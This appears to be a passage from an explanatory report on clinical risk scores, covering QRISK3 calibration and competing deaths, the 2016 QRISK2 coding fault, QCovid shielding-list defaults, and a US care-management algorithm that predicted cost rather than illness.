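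The c-statistic was 0.865 in women and 0.834 in men, close to the 0.88 and 0.86 that QRISK3's developers had found. The researchers checked calibration in all patients together, then by age band and by level of comorbidity, meaning other illnesses. They measured comorbidity with a version of the Charlson index, which gives points for serious illnesses that raise the risk of death.

| Patients | c-statistic, women | c-statistic, men | Predicted risk compared with observed risk, allowing for deaths from other causes |
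|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.865 | 0.834 | Too high, especially at higher predicted risks |
| Aged 25–44 | 0.758 | 0.757 | Somewhat too low |
| Aged 45–64 | 0.707 | 0.681 | Too high |
| Aged 65–74 | 0.641 | 0.612 | Too high |
| Aged 75–84 | 0.611 | 0.585 | Considerably too high |
| Charlson score 0 | 0.863 | 0.827 | Too high at higher predicted risks |
| Charlson score 3 or more | 0.744 | 0.695 | Too low at lower predicted risks, much too high at higher ones |

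The c-statistic is lower in every age band than in the whole population because much of QRISK3's ability to rank patients comes from differences in their ages. In a pair made up of a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old, almost any model that includes age will correctly give the older person the higher risk. Women aged 75 to 84 differ much less in age, and QRISK3 gives the higher score to the woman who develops the disease first in only 61% of pairs. It explains 58.5% of the variation in time to disease among women of all ages, but 8.1% in this oldest group.

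The calibration results depend on how researchers treat deaths from other causes. When Guthrie and colleagues ignored those deaths, QRISK3's calibration in the whole population was very good, with only slight over-prediction at the higher risks. Its developers had also ignored those deaths when they reported good calibration, so their test could not detect an error caused by ignoring them.

QRISK3's accuracy also depends on which outcome it is predicting. In *Stroke risk in older British men*, Ahmed, Ambler and colleagues found that it was relatively well calibrated for stroke in men with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use, but only weakly able to rank them by risk.

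### Deaths from other causes

A person who dies of lung cancer at 78 cannot have a first heart attack at 80. Statisticians call the cancer death a competing risk because it prevents the event the model is meant to predict. QRISK3's Cox model treats that death like a move to another practice. Follow-up ends, and the calculation proceeds as if the patient's later risk would have matched that of similar patients who stayed. This is reasonable for patients who move away but not for those who die, because they can no longer have a heart attack.

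Guthrie and colleagues found that women aged 80 to 84 developed cardiovascular disease at a rate of about 44 per 1,000 a year. *External validation of the QLifetime cardiovascular risk prediction tool* reports that, across all ages, women died of other causes about as often as they developed cardiovascular disease. Suppose, then, that we follow 1,000 women aged 80, and that each year 4% of those still alive and free of the disease develop it and another 4% die of something else. In the first year 40 develop the disease and 40 die, leaving 920. After ten years 283 have developed the disease, 283 have died of something else first, and 434 have done neither. The true ten-year risk is therefore 28.3%.

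A model that ignores the competing deaths applies the 4% rate as though nobody died of other causes, so it predicts a risk of 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. The overestimate grows with the rate of competing deaths, as two more invented groups show.

| Group | New cardiovascular disease per year | Deaths from other causes per year | Predicted ten-year risk, ignoring those deaths | True ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
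| Healthy, aged 45 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Women aged 80 | 4% | 4% | 33.5% | 28.3% |
| Women aged 80 with severe lung disease | 4% | 12% | 33.5% | 20.6% |

The 33.5% is the risk these women would face if nothing else could kill them. But a patient deciding whether to take a tablet needs to know how likely she is to get the disease, given that she may die of something else first. The choice of method can also change who qualifies for treatment. Hageman, in *The relevance of competing risk adjustment in cardiovascular risk prediction models*, reports that 44% of the people studied were above a 20% risk threshold with a Cox model, compared with 34% with a model that allowed for competing deaths.

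In *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) rebuilt QRISK3 as CRISK. They kept the same risk factors but used a Fine–Gray model, which accounts for the fact that people who die of other causes can no longer develop cardiovascular disease. A second version, CRISK-CCI, added the Charlson score to help predict those deaths. Both were generally better calibrated than QRISK3 but still over-predicted risk in some older and high-risk groups.

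At the 10% threshold, QRISK3 selected 79,825 of the 494,865 women in the test group for a statin, and CRISK-CCI selected 73,029, a net reduction of 6,796. CRISK-CCI's selection included 307 fewer women who went on to develop the disease. That is 4.5% of the reduction, whereas 11.1% of all the women QRISK3 selected developed the disease.

If statins prevent a quarter of cases, doctors would have to treat 36.1 women chosen by QRISK3, or 34.2 chosen by CRISK-CCI, to prevent one case. For men, the figures are 38.8 and 38.1. These numbers are better for comparing the tools than for estimating ten-year benefit, because average follow-up was only about six years.

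The change in who gets treatment is larger than the change in the totals. Among men with a QRISK3 score from 10% to just under 12.5%, CRISK-CCI moved 43.6% below the threshold. Among men with a score between 7.5% and 10%, it moved 22.2% above the threshold. Women selected only by CRISK-CCI were younger than those selected only by QRISK3 (average age 58 versus 63) and more likely to smoke (40% versus 20%).

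CRISK had an advantage in this comparison because Livingstone and colleagues built and tested it on different patients from the same database, while QRISK3 was built on a different database. CRISK-CCI ranked men slightly less well than QRISK3 did, with a c-statistic of 0.819 against 0.832.

### Falling disease rates and recalibration

Scores can also be wrong because of bad data, as happened with QRISK2 when SystmOne, a practice software system, had a fault. Even with correct records, a model can become miscalibrated if it is used on a population with a different rate of disease from the one it was built on. Disease rates may differ between places or change over time.

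Cardiovascular disease was moderately less common in Guthrie and colleagues' patients than in the data used to build QRISK3. Their patients came from other practices, and their study began in 2004, whereas QRISK3's data began in 1998. Rates of the disease have fallen for decades in most developed countries, so a model built on old records will tend to over-predict risk even at the practices that supplied them. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues explain that QRISK2's developers updated it every year with the latest data for this reason. The data for the 2017 version of QRISK3 ended in 2015.

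Recalibration corrects the percentages without rebuilding the whole model. If the rate of disease has fallen by a fifth for everyone since the model was built, S₀ in the equation rises from 0.98 to 0.98^0.8, or about 0.984, and the weights stay the same. The invented smoker's risk falls from 11.4% to 9.2%, which takes her below the threshold. If she did not smoke, her risk would fall from 7.8% to 6.3%. If high predictions are too high and low ones too low, researchers can also shrink all the weights by the same proportion, which pulls the predictions closer together.

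Neither adjustment changes the ranking or corrects errors that differ between patients with the same score. For example, suppose 2,000 patients all have a predicted risk of 20%. Half have serious lung disease, and 150 of these develop cardiovascular disease. The other half have no other illness, and 250 of them develop it. The observed risk across all 2,000 matches the predicted 20%, but the prediction is five percentage points too high for the patients with lung disease and five too low for the others. To correct this, the developers would have to add information about lung disease to the model or recalibrate it separately for each group.

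### When the forecast changes the treatment

A correct score can look wrong because doctors acted on it. Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a 12% risk if nobody treats them, and that the model correctly predicts this. Their GPs offer statins, everyone takes them, and the drug prevents a quarter of cases, so 90 patients develop the disease instead of 120. Researchers who compare the predicted 12% with the observed 9% may conclude that the model over-predicts.

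Recalibrating the score to 9% would do harm. The next 1,000 patients like these would fall below the 10% threshold, so their GPs would not offer them statins, and 120 of them would develop the disease. The GP needs to know the patient's risk without treatment, which was 12%.

Researchers can limit the problem by ending follow-up when a patient starts a statin, as Guthrie and colleagues did. QRISK3's developers kept following such patients, so their data include the benefit of statins prescribed during follow-up. This would make QRISK3's percentages lower than the untreated risk, counteracting the over-prediction caused by competing deaths. But patients who start statins tend to be at higher risk, so ending their follow-up may leave a group that is healthier than its scores suggest. Guthrie and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of statins is hard to separate from the general decline in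 cardiovascular disease.

The opposite can happen when doctors respond to a poor prognosis by giving less care. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) name this problem in the title of their paper, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. An invented hospital example shows how it can go unnoticed. A model predicts that 60 of 100 very ill patients will die, and that 20 of 100 less ill patients will. Both predictions are correct as long as everyone gets the usual treatment. Doctors then decide treatment is futile for anyone with a 60% risk of death and stop giving it to the very ill group, of whom 80 die instead of 60.

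The model's c-statistic rises from 0.71 to 0.80, because the patients with high scores now die even more often than those with low scores. A hospital that checked only the ranking would believe the model had improved, although 20 more patients had died. A calibration check would show more deaths than predicted, but the hospital might conclude that the model had underestimated the risk and raise the prediction to 80%. The prediction would then appear accurate for as long as doctors withheld the treatment.

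QRISK3 is less prone to this because a high score leads GPs to offer more care. If scores are wrongly low and GPs do not offer statins, more patients have heart attacks and strokes than predicted, and researchers can find the error.

### QR4

*Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2024) presented QR4, a successor to QRISK3. QR4 adds risk factors including chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a common lung disease), learning disability, Down's syndrome and several cancers, and, for women, pre-eclampsia and postnatal depression. It ranked patients only slightly better than QRISK3, with a c-statistic less than 0.01 higher in both women and men. The main gain may be for patients with the newly added conditions, who are too few to have much effect on the c-statistic for the whole population.

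QR4 uses cause-specific Cox models, which estimate the rate of cardiovascular disease among people who are still alive and free of it. Converting this rate into a patient's chance of developing the disease also requires the rate of death from other causes. This is especially important for a score that includes lung cancer, since many patients with that diagnosis will die of it within ten years. An independent test of QR4 would therefore need to compare predicted and observed risk by age and comorbidity with competing deaths counted, as Guthrie and colleagues did for QRISK3.

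Developers do not always measure how much including a patient's other illnesses improves a risk score's predictions. *Scoping review of the use of multimorbidity variables in cardiovascular disease risk* found that only four of 14 studies did so.

In August 2025, NICE revised *Cardiovascular disease prevention*, an indicator for measuring the quality of care. The revised indicator still named QRISK3 but no longer described full QRISK3 assessment as a national priority for quality improvement, following changes to the quality standard that July.

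### Whether over-prediction matters for statins

Statins are cheap and most people tolerate them well, so giving them to somewhat too many people may do little harm. Guthrie and colleagues' results largely support this view. The over-prediction was greatest in people whose risk was far above 10% anyway. In the invented group of 80-year-old women, both the predicted risk of 33.5% and the true risk of 28.3% would lead to an offer of statins. The difference in benefit between people just above the threshold and people just below it is small. If statins prevent a quarter of cases, treating 100 people with a true risk of 11% prevents 2.75 cases, and treating 100 with a risk of 9% prevents 2.25. When the researchers updated NICE's economic model to allow properly for deaths from other causes, statins remained cost-effective for almost everyone.

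The argument is weaker for a patient who dislikes taking tablets. Guthrie and colleagues asked people how much healthy life they would give up to avoid a daily statin, leaving side effects aside. Those willing to take one would give up an average of about 12 days of full health (0.034 of a year) for each year of treatment. If that burden lasts throughout treatment, a 40-year-old needs a ten-year risk of at least 8% for the benefit to outweigh it, and an 80-year-old needs at least 38%. An 80-year-old man with a score of 42% and a true risk of 34% would then lose more than he gained, but he and his GP could not tell this from his QRISK3 score, which is above the threshold.

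People also disagreed sharply about taking the tablets. Some did not mind them at all, and others would have done almost anything to avoid them. Guthrie and colleagues therefore advise against using the average burden in national cost-effectiveness calculations and recommend that GPs discuss the burden with each patient.

The case for tolerating over-prediction also depends on the drug. The same researchers tested QFracture, which predicts the risk of broken bones, and found that it greatly over-predicted risk in older people once they counted competing deaths. The usual preventive tablets, bisphosphonates, are more trouble to take than statins because patients must swallow them on an empty stomach and stay upright for at least half an hour. For anyone who minded this as much as the average person in the survey, the tablets did more harm than good at every level of fracture risk.

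Scores that are too low are also a problem, even though statins are cheap and safe. QRISK3 under-predicted risk for people with several illnesses whose predicted risk was at the lower end, so some of them may not be offered a statin that would help them. A GP who knew only that QRISK3 over-predicts risk in people with other illnesses, and mentally lowered all those patients' scores, would make this error worse.

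## Wrong data in the calculation: the QRISK2 fault and the Covid shielding list

QRISK3's errors come from the model and would remain even if every patient's record were complete. A sound formula can also produce a wrong score if the software supplies it with wrong patient data, and this has happened on a large scale in the NHS at least twice. For up to seven years, a record system used by about a third of practices misread some patients' diagnoses when it calculated their risk of heart disease. In February 2021, a national search for people at high risk from Covid filled gaps in patients' records with assumed values, most of them chosen to err towards high risk. The search added about 1.7 million people to the list of people advised to stay at home.

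### How software loses a diagnosis

SystmOne, a patient record system made by TPP, included a calculator for QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3. TPP had adapted the calculator from a product by another company, ClinRisk.

To calculate a score, the software checks the patient's record for each illness in the formula. One illness may have many codes for its different types and stages, so the software needs a list of all the codes that count as, say, diabetes. ClinRisk supplies these lists to companies that build QRISK3 into their systems, according to NHS Health Check, the national programme of check-ups for adults.

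QRISK2 used a coding system called Read 2, but SystmOne used a different one, CTV3, so codes had to be mapped from one system to their equivalents in the other. In Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said the fault arose because some codes were already missing from the tool before it became part of SystmOne, and mapping mistakes then made the problem worse.

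These mistakes can push a score either way. Suppose that CTV3 has five codes for rheumatoid arthritis, which raises the risk of heart disease, and that the calculator's list contains only four of them. If a GP has used the fifth code, the patient's record correctly shows the disease, but the calculator treats her as not having it and her score is too low. If the list wrongly includes a code for a family history of rheumatoid arthritis, the calculator treats healthy people with an affected parent as having the disease, and their scores are too high. (Both examples are invented, because NHS England's letter to practices did not name the codes involved.)

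David Geddes explained in *In full*, NHS England's June 2016 letter to practices, that the fault affected scores when the calculator filled in its own boxes from the record and when a practice searched its patient list by QRISK2 score. If a GP cleared the boxes and typed in the patient's details, the score was correct, because the formula was sound and a GP who enters "rheumatoid arthritis" by hand gives it the diagnosis directly, without relying on a list of codes. The online version of QRISK2 was unaffected for the same reason.

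### Small errors near a threshold

Tests suggested that the average gap between the old and corrected scores was fairly small. Geddes wrote in his letter that the main danger was a change that moved a patient across a treatment threshold. In 2016, NICE recommended offering a statin to patients with a ten-year risk above 10%, and tablets for mildly raised blood pressure to those with a risk above 20%.

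Take an invented woman whose other risk factors give her 4.5 times the reference rate of cardiovascular disease, where the reference ten-year risk is 2%. She also has rheumatoid arthritis, which multiplies her rate by 1.4. Her correct score and the score with the arthritis missing are:

correct: 1 − 0.98^(4.5 × 1.4) = 12.0%

arthritis missing: 1 − 0.98^4.5 = 8.7%

Her GP should offer her a statin, but sees 8.7% and does not. The same missing diagnosis affects other patients differently.

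| Score with the arthritis missing | Correct score | Effect on treatment in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 4.2% | None |
| 8.7% | 12.0% | The GP does not offer a statin |
| 16.6% | 22.5% | The GP offers a statin, but does not offer tablets for mildly raised blood pressure |
| 21.5% | 28.8% | None |

The largest error, of 7.3 percentage points, has no effect on treatment, while an error of 3.3 points leaves the woman without a statin. Of 100 patients like her, 12 would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. If statins prevent a quarter of cases, the error would lead to three cases that treatment could have prevented.

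Overestimating a patient's risk is less serious than underestimating it, but it still matters. A man with a true risk of 8.7% and a score of 12.0% may take a daily tablet that his GP would not otherwise have suggested. He gets some benefit but may also have side effects. Grant Ingrams, a GP who spoke for the BMA on IT, told Pulse that there was "potential harm both ways".

NHS England asked practices to review four groups of patients, in this order:

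1. Patients not taking a statin whose original score was below 20% and whose new score was 20% or more. This group also included patients with an original score below 20% who had a condition that calls for a statin whatever the score.
2. Patients not taking a statin whose score had gone from below 10% to between 10% and 20%.
3. Patients taking a statin whose score had gone from 10% or more to below 10%.
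4. Patients with high blood pressure but no tablets for it, whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more.

The first group took priority because its members were at the greatest risk. Many of them had probably also missed out on statins for longest, as the risk threshold for offering them was 20% until 2014.

The third group was harder to advise. A patient's new score might be below 10% only because the statin had lowered her cholesterol. Geddes's letter suggested that GPs tell these patients that nobody knew what their score would be without the statin. The patients could then choose to stay on it, or to stop and have their risk checked every year.

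### How many patients

TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. By early 2017, Pulse understood from NHS England that the figure was closer to 300,000.

These figures probably include patients whose original scores were correct and omit some whose scores were wrong. The lists sent to practices compared each patient's original score, which could be up to seven years old, with a new one based on the current record. A man correctly given 9% in 2010 might have reached 13% by 2016 simply by getting older, and would then appear in the second group. A patient whose score was wrong but stayed on the same side of both thresholds would not fit any of the four groups. TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to need to see their GP because the error itself had moved them across a threshold.

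Checking even a short list took time. Pulse's *Half of practices haven't begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reported that about half of the affected practices had not opened their lists when NHS England raised the matter with the BMA that summer. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) later offered practices £6.50 for each affected patient, funded by TPP. Practices that did not use SystmOne could also claim, because some affected patients had since moved to them.

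### Why the fault lasted so long

TPP said that some of the problems had been present since 2009. Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) reports that TPP itself told the NHS's national IT body about the fault, and that the medical devices regulator, the MHRA, heard about it on 26 April 2016. The MHRA wrote to practices on 11 May, and TPP then disabled the calculator on the regulator's orders. By 9 June the MHRA (2016) had confirmed that TPP had fixed the fault.

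However, GP leaders said in Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months. Someone therefore seems to have suspected a problem earlier, which is hard to reconcile with NHS England's account that TPP identified the errors in April. The regulator said it would investigate whether the tool should have stayed in use for so long.

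The warnings cover only the last few months of the seven years. The reasons nobody noticed earlier can only be inferred, but one is probably that the wrong scores were believable. A score of 8.7% does not look odd for a woman in her fifties, and her GP had no second figure to compare it with. Errors in opposite directions would also partly cancel out, so a practice's average score might barely change.

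Later illness would not have exposed the fault either. If the woman with a score of 8.7% had a heart attack, her GP would have no reason to suspect the calculator, because about one in 11 people with that score will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. The published tests of QRISK2 would also have missed the fault, because researchers test the formula on data they have prepared themselves and do not use SystmOne's code lists.

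A GP could have caught the error by noticing that the calculator had not filled in the arthritis box, but the calculator fills in the boxes so that GPs don't have to, and a GP running a search across thousands of patients does not look at individual boxes. TPP could have checked more reliably by scoring a sample of patients twice, once from the record and once by hand. Any difference between the two scores would have suggested a fault in the code lists.

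The episode has made some suppliers wary of building risk calculators into record systems. Ardens, which makes templates for GP software, cites the 2016 fault as a reason for not producing a built-in QRISK3 calculator. It directs GPs to the online version instead. According to Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns*, this means typing in 22 pieces of information for each patient. In 2023/24, 92% of risk scores still came from QRISK2. Manual entry avoids mapping errors, but Ardens warns that GPs can mistype the data.

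### QCovid and the shielding list

From March 2020, the government advised people at very high risk from Covid to "shield", which meant staying at home and avoiding face-to-face contact. The NHS kept their names on the Shielded Patient List. At first, the NHS chose people mainly for single conditions or treatments, such as an organ transplant. QCovid, a model developed at the University of Oxford, instead combined many risk factors to estimate a person's chance of catching Covid and then dying or going into hospital.

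In February 2021, NHS Digital, which then ran the NHS's national IT, used QCovid to score adults who might be at high risk but were not already on the shielding list, according to its *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment*. The scores used coded information from seven national datasets. *Shielding*, a training module for GPs by Hazell, Leach and Dhillon (2021), says that NHS Digital added people to the list if their risk of catching Covid and dying from it was at least 0.5%, or at least ten times that of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors.

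To save time and spare practices work, NHS Digital added these people without asking their GPs first. They received letters advising them to shield, and the NHS asked GPs to give 820,000 of them priority for vaccination.

### Filling the gaps

QCovid needs a value for every risk factor, but many records have gaps. When the value for certain risk factors was missing, NHS Digital used a default.

| Missing information | Value used |
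|---|---|
| Body mass index (BMI) | 31, just inside the obese range |
| Ethnicity | The group with the highest risk, Black African |
| Sex | The sex with the higher risk, male |
| Postcode | Average deprivation |

NHS Digital has explained the BMI figure in two ways. On its website, it describes 31 as the "midpoint" of the data it had. It told Pulse (*Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data*) that it treated these patients as obese because obese people were the most vulnerable. The figure of 31 is exactly halfway between 15 and 47, the limits NHS Digital set for BMI values, so "midpoint" may not mean the BMI of a typical patient.

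Even a true midpoint of recorded BMIs could be too high for people with no recorded BMI, because doctors do not weigh patients at random. *A population-based cohort study of obesity, ethnicity and COVID-19 mortality* reports that only 52.4% of people in England had a coded BMI from the ten years before the pandemic. Those who did were more likely to visit their GP often and to have other illnesses. Similarly, in *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records*, the 6% of people with no recorded ethnicity were younger than the rest and had fewer illnesses. The high-risk defaults therefore tended to apply to people who were healthier than average, though this was less true of the people NHS Digital scored, because it had already selected them as possibly at high risk.

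NHS Digital told Pulse that about 430,000 patients had at least one default value. Pulse's report does not make clear whether these patients were all among the 1.7 million people added to the list, in which case they would make up about a quarter of the additions, or among everyone scored, including those who fell below the thresholds. Either way, 430,000 is not the number of people wrongly told to shield, because some would have qualified with complete records. A default could also be correct, or too low, as it would be for someone whose true BMI was 38.

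Other users of risk models fill gaps differently. The online QRISK2 calculator replaces a missing test result with a value predicted from the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, according to *Cardiometabolic health, prescribed antipsychotics and health-related quality of life*. *External validation of the QCovid 2 and 3 risk prediction algorithms*, a study of later versions of QCovid in Scotland, had no reliable ethnicity data and treated everyone as white British, the group that made up 96% of the population. This assumption is correct for most Scottish patients but understates the risk of those in higher-risk groups. Using the most likely value makes the average score more accurate, whereas using a high-risk default misses fewer vulnerable people.

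### Past gestational diabetes

Within about a week of the new letters, GPs were hearing from young, healthy women who did not understand why they had received one. Many had had gestational diabetes, a rise in blood sugar during pregnancy that often goes away after the birth. GPs raised the problem, Pulse reported it on a Friday, and by that Sunday NHS Digital had acknowledged that the calculation treated some of these women as diabetic.

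Hazell and colleagues explain that QCovid had no separate input for gestational diabetes, so the calculation used the one for type 2 diabetes, a long-term illness. Even a perfectly coded record of gestational diabetes could therefore give a misleading score.

The threshold based on relative risk made young women especially likely to be affected. In an invented example, a 30-year-old woman's risk of catching Covid and dying would be 1 in 100,000 if she had no risk factors. If diabetes multiplies this by 4, the default ethnicity by 2 and the default BMI by 1.3, the combined multiplier is 10.4. That puts her on the list, although her calculated risk is only about 1 in 10,000. The diabetes error alone would multiply her risk by 4 and the defaults alone by 2.6, and neither would be enough to put her on the list.

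NHS Digital argued that a single default value was "highly unlikely" to put someone over the threshold. The example is consistent with that, but it also shows why this is limited reassurance about people with several missing values, or with a coding error as well as a missing value.

GPs received a flowchart for dealing with these women. A woman could come off the list if she had no other significant condition, a BMI between 16 and 41, and a normal or slightly raised result on a blood sugar test taken within the past year and since the birth. If she had not had the test, she stayed on the list until she did. Many areas had paused routine blood tests because of the pandemic, so some women would have had to wait. The tests were also useful in themselves, because women who have had gestational diabetes are more likely to develop type 2 diabetes and should have a check every year.

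Hazell and colleagues say that women who were pregnant and had gestational diabetes at the time were correctly on the list, often because of their relative risk. These women could decide for themselves whether to follow the shielding advice.

### A diagnosis in the wrong record

Some women who were carrying a fetus with Down's syndrome had the condition coded in their records as their own. Adults with Down's syndrome were on the shielding list, so these women were wrongly added to it.

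NHS Digital's account suggests that this was not a QCovid coding error, although Pulse described it as one. By the time of the QCovid run, the national rules for the shielding list already covered Down's syndrome, and NHS Digital left people with that code out of the run partly because it knew about the coding problem. The mistake in the records would have affected any software that read them, however well its developers had matched the codes.

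The NHS found this error through its own work on the list, and GPs then had to find the patients. Pulse reports that NHS England asked practices to search for everyone coded as having Down's syndrome, check each record and replace any wrong codes. To take a woman off the list, practices also had to add a code for low or moderate Covid risk. If the baby had been born, they had to check that the child's record contained the diagnosis. If the code was missing, software could treat the child as not having the condition.

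### What the GP could see

A patient added to the shielding list through QCovid had a high-risk flag on her GP record. A note beside the flag showed that the national assessment had added her and whether the calculation had used a default in place of a missing value. If it had, the GP could ask for her ethnicity or weigh her, then enter the details in an online version of QCovid.

The new result could differ from the original even if both calculations were correct. Hazell and colleagues point out that the national search also used hospital data, and that a diagnosis might have been added or removed since. They also warn GPs against using a low QCovid score to take someone off the original shielding list. Those patients had largely stayed at home during the first wave, so fewer of them died, and a model built on data from that period underestimates their risk.

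### The case for precaution, and its costs

NHS Digital used high-risk defaults because it did not want to leave out anyone who needed protection. The advice to shield was voluntary, and a GP could remove a patient from the list, whereas someone wrongly left off might catch Covid before being offered a vaccine. At the threshold risk of 0.5%, about five in every 1,000 people would be expected to catch Covid and die.

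The same argument is much weaker for people added because of their relative risk. Among 1,000 women like the invented 30-year-old, about 0.1 would be expected to die, even with her inflated score. A cautious default is easy to justify for a 75-year-old with lung disease, but it may do a young woman more harm than good if it leads her to stay away from work and family for weeks.

While vaccine doses were scarce, vaccinating a healthy woman early also meant that someone else had to wait. Removing her from the list did not reverse this, since NHS Digital said that women removed because of past gestational diabetes would still be vaccinated earlier.

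Practices had to deal with the resulting confusion. Lucy Martin, a GP in Dudley, told Pulse that rechecking patients had taken her practice "many hours" and had still not resolved everything. Simon Hodes, a GP in Watford, described a huge number of calls and said practices had received no extra resources to handle them. After the QRISK2 fault, by contrast, the software company had paid towards the work.

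NHS Digital could have avoided some of these problems while keeping the precaution. It knew which scores depended on defaults, so it could have told those patients that their records were incomplete and asked them for the missing details. It could also have applied the defaults only to people near the 0.5% threshold, where a missed patient was in the most danger. Both would have taken time to set up, and speed mattered in February 2021.

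The QRISK2 fault suggests that an underestimate of risk might have gone uncorrected, although one reader of Pulse's report on gestational diabetes objected that it would have caused no distress and "could have been corrected". Patients whose QRISK2 scores were too low received no letter and had no reason to complain, and some of the errors lasted seven years. The diabetes error came to light in about a week because the women received letters that did not match what they knew about their own health.

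QCovid could also miss people without anyone noticing. The high-risk defaults covered BMI, ethnicity and sex, but not illnesses that nobody had coded. Hazell and colleagues tell GPs that missing data may have caused the national search to overlook patients who meet the threshold. NHS Digital let practices see which patients it had scored but left off the list, some of whom were close to the threshold. But that information did not cover anyone it had never scored, including any patients whose records made them look too healthy to need scoring.

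## A US care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A score can miss ill patients, even when their records are complete and the calculation is correct, if the model predicts something other than what its users care about. Hospitals in the United States used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra support, but its developers had trained it to predict what each patient's care would cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The cost predictions were accurate for both groups, so checking calibration against cost would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

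### The programme and its two thresholds

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and closer coordination of their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to decide who should get them. The software in this case reached 70 million patients a year, according to slides in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*.

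Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were insured under contracts that gave the hospital a financial stake in the cost of their care. The main analysis covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Their average age was 51.

The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctor, the American counterpart of a GP, who received information from their records and decided whether they would benefit. For a doctor with 2,000 scored patients, the hospital would automatically identify 60, ask the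 doctor to consider 840 and send no prompt about the other 1,100.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Counts of diagnoses can mislead, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From other studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap would correspond to a 7.6% difference in death rates and the HbA1c gap to a 30% difference.

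Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients, but their average score was only slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and their care cost only 12% more a year. A hospital that compared only average scores would have missed this problem, because the higher average could look like the system was giving Black patients a little extra attention.

To estimate how many places were affected, the researchers simulated swapping a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

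That second figure, which is often quoted, comes from swaps based on the illnesses patients turned out to have in the year being predicted. That information is not available when a model produces a score, so a better algorithm would not achieve the same figure. When the researchers trained an actual model to predict illness, 26.7% of its highest-risk group were Black.

### How an accurate cost prediction hides illness

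The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Spending is an imperfect stand-in for illness because, although sicker people usually cost more, patients generate costs only when they receive care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the gap was $1,144.

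Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients, and a model predicts these costs perfectly.

| Chronic conditions | Cost of a White patient | Cost of a Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,400 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,600 |

A score of $8,000 now means four conditions in a White patient and five in a Black patient. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000, a White patient qualifies with five conditions and a Black patient needs six, even though the model predicts both patients' costs correctly.

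Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because the previous year's spending and procedures already reflect the difference in care. The model tends to predict low future spending for people with low past spending.

Obermeyer and colleagues define the absence of bias as a form of calibration that compares the two groups at each score. If R is the score and Y is an outcome, they ask whether

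average Y among Black patients with score R = average Y among White patients with score R

Black and White patients with the same risk score had nearly equal costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. However, Black and White patients with the same score were not equally ill. Recalibrating the model could not have fixed this, because its cost predictions were already about right.

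It is harder to establish why less was spent on equally ill Black patients. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests late treatment. Insurance cannot be the whole explanation, since everyone in the study had it. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which can make it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and to mistrust and discrimination. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

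### Changing the label

The researchers then built three new models on the hospital's data, each trained in the same way but with a different label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. They trained the models on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

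| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Share of group who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%, while the other columns changed much less. A health system that made this switch would capture almost the same share of avoidable costs (18.2% instead of 18.7%). It would mainly lose patients who are expensive for other reasons, some of whom a care-management nurse could do little to help.

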